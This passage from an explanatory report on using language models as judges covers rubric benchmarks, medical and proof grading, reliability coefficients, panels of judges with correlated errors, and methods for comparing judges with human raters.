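| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 91.3 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.8 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
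| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge in each field matches the annotators or comes close, although the comparison favours the annotators because the final labels come from their own marks. Even small recent models do well on research reports. The models differ much more on the coding records because these are seven times as long and the evidence for one item may be in several places.

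On research reports, the judges did best on items about format and worse on items about logic and facts. In coding, they did worst on items about tool use and project rules, but those category scores are imprecise because only 145 of the 843 coding items are unmet. If the unmet rate is the same in every category, the two smaller categories, planning and tool use, have about 16 unmet items each, and one wrong mark on an unmet item changes that category's score by about 3 points.

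Peng and colleagues also read the judges' explanations for their mistaken verdicts. Some judges accepted partial evidence. One item required all information in a report to date from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the report because of its stated time frame, overlooking older evidence in the text. Others added requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a report that described the right software filter because the report did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

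A judge's strictness can depend on the kind of work. GPT-5.4 tended to be strict on coding work and lenient on research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be the reverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was lenient on both. The three judges' mistakes overlapped by an average of only 16% on reports and 21% on coding, which is one reason to consider panels of judges.

### Prompts, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues tried several ways of running six of the judges on a fixed fifth of the cases. If unmet items are as common there as in the whole set, the subset has only about 29 unmet coding items. One wrong mark in a small category could move a judge's overall coding score by 3 or 4 points, so only large differences are informative.

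A strict prompt told the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence, and a flexible one told it to accept equivalent wording. On research reports, neither changed any judge's score by more than 4 points. On coding work, the strict prompt raised the scores of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The evidence for this is mixed, since Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six judges on coding. The results show that a prompt tuned for one judge may lower another's score.

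Marking several items in one call saves money because the judge reads the output only once. On research reports, batches of two to four items changed scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On coding work, every judge did worse with four or five items in a call, and losses of 20 to 35 points were common with five. GLM-5.1 lost 35 points, which would put it at about 50, the chance level. A judge that marks every item as met also scores 50, so some judges may have largely stopped finding violations when checking several items in a long record.

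Repeated votes helped a little. Taking the majority of five votes by the same judge changed scores on research reports by between −0.1 and +1.1 points and on coding work by between −0.1 and +4.3. Further votes added almost nothing. If a single vote on an item is right with probability $p$, the majority of an odd number $k$ of independent votes is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

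A majority vote of three raises an 80% chance of being right to 90% but lowers a 20% chance to 10%. Voting therefore makes a judge more consistent on every item, including those it usually gets wrong. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding items, and its score fell by 3.6 points with nine votes.

### Medical advice and disagreement among physicians

Physicians marking medical advice often cannot settle their differences by rereading the evidence, as RuVerBench's annotators could. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The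 score is calculated as in the loan example.

OpenAI compared its judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 marks by 186 physicians behind this comparison. Most cases have two marks, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.709. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so that the more common mark does not dominate. In a replication on 3,000 cases, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, and 0.681 among the physicians.

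These results suggest that GPT-4.1 marks about as well as one physician, but a judge could do better. As a rough illustration, suppose two physicians make independent errors at the same rate and agree 77.5% of the time. Each would be right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, shows a similar gap. Two physicians' marks had a balanced F1 of 0.756 with each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 with the final marks reached after resolving their differences. Resolved marks are therefore the best reference for a judge, although the two higher scores are somewhat inflated because the final marks draw on the physicians' own.

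A few unusually harsh or lenient physicians do not explain the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer test cases could help somewhat, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

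A judge's agreement with physicians also depends on the items. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, the same GPT-4.1 judge matched the physicians' resolved verdict on 189 of 197 items, or 96%. These items were much clearer, judging by the kappa between two physicians, which was 0.90 compared with 0.51 in JHealthBench-L.

At the other extreme, *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) had Gemma 4 31B choose the safer of two medical answers. The judge's kappa with clinicians was only 0.31, the same as the clinicians' kappa with one another. More clinical labels of the same kind would not show whether the judge or the clinicians were right.

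### Errors that no rubric item covers

All these comparisons take the rubric as given. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested the rubrics themselves by planting medical errors in answers:

1. The model o3 answered questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks.
2. A second model inserted one error into a copy of each answer, such as a wrong dose, and left the rest unchanged. It did not see the rubric.
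3. A judge scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric.

Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie between the two versions. Farrow and colleagues calculated the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting a tie as half, so an uninformative rubric gets 0.5. HealthBench did best, with 0.599. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's 11, was close to 0.5.

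Replacing the judge did not solve the problem, as ties were still the most common result when Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 marked a set of HealthBench pairs again. Criteria written for the specific question did better than general ones (0.61 compared with 0.54), but only if they mentioned the fact altered by the error. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the clinicians agreed strongly that these errors mattered. A rubric's author can foresee that an answer should mention a drug, but not every wrong dose the answer might give.

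A general item such as "contains a dosage error" applies to more errors but makes the judge rely on its own medical knowledge. When Farrow and colleagues added one such item for each type of planted error, the judge caught 91% of invented studies, but it also often marked real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

Searching for evidence on each claim found many of the errors that the rubrics had missed. Among 380 pairs with tied scores, the search identified the planted error as a claim to check in 89% of cases and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those. But it also marked at least one claim as unsupported in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified that the originals were free of errors, so some of these warnings may have been correct. A developer could use such a search alongside a rubric to decide which answers a clinician should read.

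### Written proofs

In a proof, one wrong step can invalidate everything after it, so marking schemes often combine points for each step with caps on the total. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four steps earn 1, 2, 2 and 2 points, but a proof with a flawed lemma can get at most 5 of the 7. The paper's dataset, ProofBench, has 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Five experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert marked, the marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

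The table shows how often a judge came within one point of the experts' mark, depending on what it received along with the proof.

| Judge | Problem only | Reference proof | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.5% | 65.3% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 57.0% | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6% | 39.9% | 70.0% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5% | 30.3% | 68.5% | 66.4% |
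| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.0% | 50.4% | 39.7% |

Without a marking scheme or reference proof, all of these judges marked too high, by an average of 0.9 points for o3 and 2.6 for GPT-4o. The marking scheme improved them far more than a reference proof did, probably because it states how many points to deduct for each gap. Providing the reference proof as well as the scheme helped only o3. The experts used the same schemes, so part of the gain comes from giving the judge the experts' instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable.

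The judges in that study date from 2024 and 2025, but a more recent test also found that judges fell short of experts. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.76, higher than any of the 20 models tested achieved. The set covers only six problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

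Judges do better when they only have to pass or fail a proof. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave several judges 200 proofs with reference solutions and counted a human mark of 6 or 7 as a pass. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human decision 85.5% of the time (kappa 0.68), and the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed 87.5% of the time (kappa 0.72). A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. Judging the 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Opus 4.7.

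The order of the two judges is not reliable, because GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs. The more expensive models were also better at ranking proofs by quality. Grayzel suggests that cheap judges do well here because the reference solution leaves them less to work out themselves. This fits the earlier finding by Krumdick and colleagues that a correct reference lets a judge grade answers to questions it cannot solve.

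Judges can also be harsher than experts. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants marking students' proofs agreed with each other on solution quality 87% of the time, but with a language model only 67% and 63% of the time, respectively. The model often found real mistakes but rated them as more serious than the assistants did, and it required steps that the course allowed students to skip.

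*QEDBENCH* (2026), a test with university-level proofs, found that judges were similarly harsh in mathematical analysis, where experts accept some standard steps without explanation, but too lenient in discrete mathematics. A marking scheme could reduce both problems by defining major and minor errors and listing the steps a proof may omit.

### Reliability coefficients from test theory

Expert marks are expensive, so some researchers borrow coefficients from educational testing that need none. One of these, KR-20, measures whether outputs that meet one item on a rubric also tend to meet the others:

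$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of items, $p_j$ is the share of outputs marked as meeting item $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the outputs' total marks. The formula does not measure whether any mark is correct, so a high value does not prove that the judge is reliable.

Suppose two judges use a rubric of four items, each worth one point. In the table, each group of four digits represents one output, where 1 means an item was met and 0 means it was not.

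| Outputs and judge | Marks | Totals | Wrong marks | KR-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong and two weak outputs, perfect judge | 1111, 1110, 0001, 0000 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0 of 16 | 0.8 |
| Four mixed outputs, perfect judge | 1110, 1101, 0010, 0001 | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| The same mixed outputs, careless judge | 1111, 1111, 0000, 0000 | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 4 of 16 | 1 |

Half the outputs meet each item in every row, so the sum in the formula is always 1. Only the variance of the totals changes, from 2.5 to 1 to 4. The perfect judge's coefficient drops from 0.8 to 0 because the second set of outputs varies less in overall quality. The careless judge marks everything by overall impression and gets a quarter of the marks wrong, but its coefficient is 1 because its marks exaggerate the differences between outputs.

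Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found the same problem with a real judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct marks were known. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

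Two other coefficients that teams might mistake for accuracy were also misleading. At four pass marks, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were 90% to 96% accurate, but the dependability index was only 0.52 to 0.74 for the judge's marks and 0.54 to 0.68 for the correct marks. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was only 0.75 to 0.85 even for the correct marks, because it treats the checklist as a random sample of possible items and counts the chance variation from that sampling as error.

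Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on the correct marks as well, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects each item. Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the items that an answer did not meet and rejected 0.1% of the items that an answer did meet. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors, so a developer would know which items to rewrite first.

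## Experiments with panels of judges

Repeated votes by one judge helped only a little on rubric items, because a judge tends to repeat its own mistakes. A panel of different models should do better if its members are rarely wrong about the same outputs, since the majority can then outvote whichever judge is wrong.

### Why independent votes help

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published what people now call the Condorcet jury theorem. If every voter is right more than half the time and the votes are independent, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the panel grows. Independence means that one voter's mistake on a question doesn't make another voter more likely to get it wrong. If the voters are right less than half the time, a larger panel is less accurate. The table shows how often the majority is right on yes-or-no questions.

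| Independent judges | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% | Each right 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% | 78% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% | 84% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% | 90% |

With nine judges that are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, majority voting cuts the error rate from 30% to about 10%. But if all nine are wrong on the same questions, the error rate stays at 30%.

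The correlation φ between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Real panels fall between these extremes. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30% of questions. Both are wrong on 9% of questions if their errors are independent, and on about 17% if φ is 0.391.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turns this correlation into a number of effective votes, using a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for survey samples. If the errors of $k$ judges have variance $\sigma^2$ and a mean correlation of φ, their average has variance

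$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\varphi\right]$$

The average of $n$ independent votes has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would vary as much as the panel does:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

For nine judges with φ = 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. Five judges would already give 1.95, and no number of judges could give more than 1/0.391, or 2.56.

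The formula describes how much the panel's average varies, so it does not directly predict accuracy. But two independent votes are a low benchmark, because two equally good judges are together only as accurate as one. If they agree, the second vote changes nothing, and if they disagree, the tie has to be broken at random.

### Nine models on questions with 100 human labels

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They answered 1,000 questions from each of three natural language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each question has labels from 100 people, and the most common label counts as correct.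 Kohli repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, whose gold labels were not chosen this way.

To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for questions on which people disagreed a little, somewhat or a lot. Kohli then simulated each judge's votes independently at these rates and took the majority.

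| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

On the three inference datasets, the panel fell 8 to 22 points short of what independent judges would have achieved. The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tests and was 0.2 points behind on MNLI, a difference well within the margin of error.

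The judges' errors are correlated partly because every judge is more likely to miss the majority label when a question divides people. Kohli estimates that ten randomly drawn human labels per question would amount to only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on these datasets. Some of the judges' mistakes were also defensible. On the 51 MNLI questions where all nine judges missed the majority label, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. Still, the models had only about half as many effective votes as the people, and the result on RewardBench was no better.

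Changing the prompt or the randomness of the judges' output had almost no effect. Having them reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes on MNLI to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different developers did not make their errors independent either. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

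Better ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its measured accuracy and tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the judges' error rates from their pattern of agreement, without gold labels. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with similar errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

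A much larger panel did not help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models answer questions from the same three inference datasets and found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also measured how closely the panel's split of votes matched the split among people, which is a better test when the answer is contested. On MNLI, the mean squared difference between the two splits was 0.197. Drawing $m$ random human labels per question would give about 0.454/$m$, so the 32 models matched the human split about as well as 0.454/0.197, or 2.3, people would. The equivalent was 3.8 people on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. A different panel of 32 models, which labelled comments as toxic or not, was equivalent to only 1.5 people.

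The choice of panel members made some difference. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them with models whose errors overlapped less. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, even though the new members ranked 15th or lower on their own. The true gain is probably a little smaller, because they chose and tested the panels on the same questions.

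### The average member and the best member

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter et al., 2024), the study that introduced panels, seems to contradict these results. It reported that a panel of three cheap models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) agreed with people better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the price. The judges decided whether an answer to a factual question contained the reference answer. The table shows Cohen's kappa with human annotators on three question sets, with averages calculated from the published figures for each member.

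| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average member of the panel | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Kohli describes this study as a comparison with the average judge, but it mainly compared the panel with GPT-4, which was not a member. Its results for individual members show the same pattern as Kohli's, with the panel clearly beating its average member and roughly matching its best one. In Kohli's MNLI test, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, the best judge 71.8% and the panel 72.0%.

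GPT-4 was also a weak baseline, partly because of its prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was using outside knowledge when the task was only to match an answer to a reference. Adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which removed most of the panel's lead.

A panel is therefore most useful to a developer who does not know which judge is best. The best judge varies by task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of Kohli's judges on RewardBench, but on MNLI it was right only 68.3% of the time, less often than the panel. A developer who has some gold labels for the task can use them to find a good single judge and avoid paying for the others.

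### Panels that mark rubrics

Newer models give similar results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested judges on 5,003 output-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human marks. The outputs included student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Three of the judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The fourth was a decision model, either Jev or Perplexity's Decider, which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

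They compared the median verdict of the four judges with the verdict of the most accurate one. The median was not clearly better on any dataset with either decision model. This remained true when the language models read the whole rubric at once, when they reasoned for longer, and when they were replaced with more expensive models from the same developers. The samples were too small to rule out modest gains, since some criteria had only a few dozen outputs.

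A decision model and an ordinary judge can make many of the same mistakes, even though they work very differently. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's 84 most confident wrong verdicts, 12 from each of seven datasets with graded scales. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these items, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Most of Jev's confident errors were on items where the human raters had disagreed, so some may reflect uncertain labels more than bad judgment.

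Other evidence favours panels. According to *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, an earlier study of German exam scripts found that pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks (weighted kappa) by up to 0.15 over the best single model. That is a big gain, but the typical gain in the study was smaller. Pooling may help more with marks on a long scale than with yes-or-no verdicts, because a mark that is slightly too high can offset one that is slightly too low.

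### Weighting weak judges instead of dropping them

If the best member often matches the whole panel, the obvious response is to drop the weak judges. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues against this for developers who have gold labels and want to know how likely a verdict is to be right. The method works as follows:

1. Half of the labelled pairs form a calibration set, on which the developer measures each judge's accuracy, $p$.
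2. Each judge's vote gets a weight of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The weight is 1.39 for a judge that is right 80% of the time, 0.41 at 60%, zero at 50% and −0.85 at 30%.
3. The sum of the weighted votes gives a raw probability that one answer is better.
4. A curve with three parameters, fitted on the calibration set, corrects raw probabilities that are too high or too low.

Suppose judges with accuracies of 80%, 60% and 30% vote for answers A, B and B. A simple majority picks B, but the third judge is usually wrong, so its vote for B counts in favour of A. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of the judge's accuracy gives 1.39 − 0.41 + 0.85 = 1.83 in favour of A, or a probability of 86%. A judge that is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, provided that there are labels to tell which it is.

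Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges, many of them reward models, with smaller panels made up of the three, five or ten most accurate members. After the final correction, the full panel gave better probabilities in 11 of 12 comparisons. On RewardBench 2, the full panel had a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the top five; log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

These losses are too good to trust. On JudgeBench, the correction hardly changed the order of the scores, yet it raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. The most likely explanation is that nearly all the test labels were the same, for example because the data recorded whether each judge was right instead of which answer it chose. The curve could then reach 100% by always predicting that label, regardless of the judges' verdicts.

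The results before this correction do not have the same problem, and they support dropping weak judges. On JudgeBench, weighted votes from all 38 judges were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the best three. The full panel was also far too confident. It gave its answer a probability of at least 90% on 87% of the pairs, but was right on only 78% of these. Correlated errors would produce this overconfidence, because adding up the votes as if they were independent counts the same evidence many times.

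Li's theory and Kohli's experiment are compatible on the main point. Someone who knew exactly how every combination of votes relates to the right answer could never do worse by seeing one more vote, since they could ignore it. This holds even if the judges' errors are correlated, but it doesn't establish how much the extra vote helps. Kohli found that it helps very little. Li also proves that errors shrink exponentially as informative judges join the panel, but that result requires independent judges, and Kohli's data show that real ones are far from independent. A weak judge may still be worth including, but the developer should check on separate labelled examples that it improves the panel.

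### Debate between judges

Judges can also read one another's arguments before they vote. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this with small models of up to 14 billion parameters, which were given the right answer and marked other answers as correct or incorrect. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. Debate lowered accuracy in every set-up tested. Ordinary voting did no harm, but the best panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

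Yang and colleagues saw large gains from debate when they paired a weak judge with a much stronger one. Pairs of strong judges, or of judges from the same family, gained at most 5 points over their first round, and missing records make even these gains hard to interpret. Debate also makes agreement between judges less informative, because a judge that has read another's argument no longer gives an independent opinion.

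### Random variation, one-sided bias and disputed cases

The evidence for panels is stronger for some purposes than for others. If the aim is to make verdicts more repeatable, running one judge several times is enough, but this barely improves accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that the errors of repeated runs on LLMBar had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Five runs are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.34 at a correlation of 0.68.

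Panels of different models are more useful for offsetting the bias of one model or family. In Verga and colleagues' tests, individual judges tended to overrate their own answers. The panel's errors in scoring different models had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that averaging judges' scores reduced bias in ratings of sentiment and toxicity. Most of the benefit came from adding a second judge, and judges beyond the third added little. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to offset this kind of bias. Gemini was the strictest, and a majority vote keeps it from deciding a result alone.

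Averaging judges' scores cannot remove a bias that all the judges share. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored medical diagnoses. The three agreed closely but were consistently stricter than human experts, so the researchers had to use 300 expert scores to adjust the panel's scores. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same problem on six of their seven datasets with graded scales, where Jev and all three language models gave lower marks than people did.

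Disagreement within a panel is a useful sign that a verdict may be wrong. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions and right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681, the majority was right on only 63.1%. People who reviewed all the disputed questions would see about 90% of the panel's errors, compared with 68% if they reviewed the same number at random. But they would have to review two thirds of the questions, and they would miss the errors in the unanimous verdicts. About 9% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the judges were independent.

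Repeated runs of a single model may also reveal doubtful cases. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared four measures of confidence, including the models' own statements of confidence, on 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions. Only the share of repeated attempts that reached the same answer was a good guide to how often the answer was right. The study tested models on answering questions, so the result may not carry over to judges.

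Some developers accept an output only if every judge accepts it, a rule that *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies to database queries written by models. Suppose three independent judges each accept 90% of good outputs and reject 80% of bad ones. Requiring unanimity raises the share of bad outputs rejected to 99%, but lowers the share of good ones accepted to 73%. The Youden index, which is the sum of these two shares minus 1, rises only from 0.70 to 0.72, while a majority vote would raise it to 0.87. Unanimity is therefore worthwhile only when accepting a bad output is much worse than rejecting a good one. Both rules help less when the judges' errors are correlated.

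Sending doubtful cases to another model mainly saves money. Rao and Callison-Burch let a decision model settle the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model in the same price tier as their main judges. This raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, but on most datasets it could match the best language model for less than half the cost. The second model tends to be wrong about the same cases as the first, so a person or a checker is more likely than another model to correct the remaining errors.

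## Studies that compare judges with human raters

Neither a panel nor a checker can settle which verdict is right on contested matters such as tone, helpfulness and style. Before measuring a judge on these matters, a developer has to decide whose opinion it should match.

### The majority, the spread or one group's standard

Suppose 100 people read the loan reply and say whether its tone is fine or too formal. Of the 60 experienced programmers, 50 say it is fine, but only 10 of the 40 beginners do. Developers usually keep only the majority label, which is "fine" by 60 votes to 40. That label would be the same if all 100 readers had agreed, and it doesn't show that three quarters of the beginners found the tone too formal.

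| The judge's aim | Ideal verdict on this reply | How to score the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The majority | "Fine" | How often it matches the most common label |
| The spread of opinion | 60% "fine", 40% "too formal" | How far its percentages are from the human ones |
| The beginners' standard | "Too formal" | How often it matches most beginners |

The beginners' standard makes the most sense here because the user said they were new to programming. The spread is more useful to a developer who wants to know how many users a reply will put off.

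Even the full count of votes can mislead if raters had to choose a single option. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with asking raters to select every option they find reasonable. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic when they must choose one answer. They may be sure that it is toxic while the other 60% are sure that it isn't, or all the raters may find both answers reasonable. The recorded votes are the same in both cases, but a site that hides comments when at least half of readers would find "toxic" a reasonable answer should hide this one only in the second case.

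Guerdan and colleagues write the recorded votes on an item as $O = F E \theta$. Here $\theta$ is the share of raters who would endorse each set of options after careful thought, $E$ describes their slips of attention, and $F$ describes how they pick one option from a set. A judge may pick differently from people when two options are reasonable, so the judge that best matches raters' forced choices can poorly match what they consider reasonable. In a test of five commercial models on online comments, the judge that the usual method selected performed 34% worse than the one selected after accounting for this difference in picking. Developers can avoid the problem by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

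### The alternative annotator test

A judge that matches the majority label 80% of the time may be good or bad, depending on how often a single person matches it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with individual people. Their test works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same sample of outputs, usually 50 to 100, and the judge labels them too.
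2. The developer sets one person aside. For each output, the developer calculates what share of the remaining people agree with the judge, and what share agree with the person set aside.
3. Whichever has the higher share gets a point. If the shares are equal, both get a point.
4. The developer averages the points over all outputs. For person $j$, this gives $\rho_j^f$ for the judge and $\rho_j^h$ for the person.
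5. The judge beats this person if $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$ by a statistically significant margin. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
6. The developer repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

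Suppose three crowd workers, Ana, Ben and Cara, label the tone of 100 replies as fine or not. All three agree on 70 replies, and the judge gives a different label on 8 of these. Ana disagrees with the other two workers on 2 replies, and the judge sides with those two on 1 of them. Ben disagrees with the other two on 11 replies, and the judge sides against him on 9. Cara disagrees with the other two on 17, and the judge sides against her on 15.

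| Person set aside | Only the judge gets a point | Only the person gets a point | Both do | $\rho_j^f$ | $\rho_j^h$ | Judge wins at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 8 | 91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | No |
| Ben | 9 | 8 | 83 | 0.92 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Cara | 15 | 8 | 77 | 0.92 | 0.85 | Yes |

With Cara set aside, the judge gains whenever Ana and Ben agree and the judge matches their label but Cara doesn't. When Ana and Ben disagree, any label matches exactly one of them, so the judge and Cara always tie. The judge does worse than Ana by 0.07, which is within the allowance of 0.1, but 100 replies are too few to show that the true gap is also below 0.1. The judge still passes because it beats two of the three people.

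The result depends heavily on the allowance. The same judge would beat none of the three raters with no allowance and all of them with the 0.2 suggested for experts. In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3. The suggested allowance is largest when the raters are experts, because experts cost the most. A developer who cares more about quality than cost should choose a smaller allowance before seeing the results.

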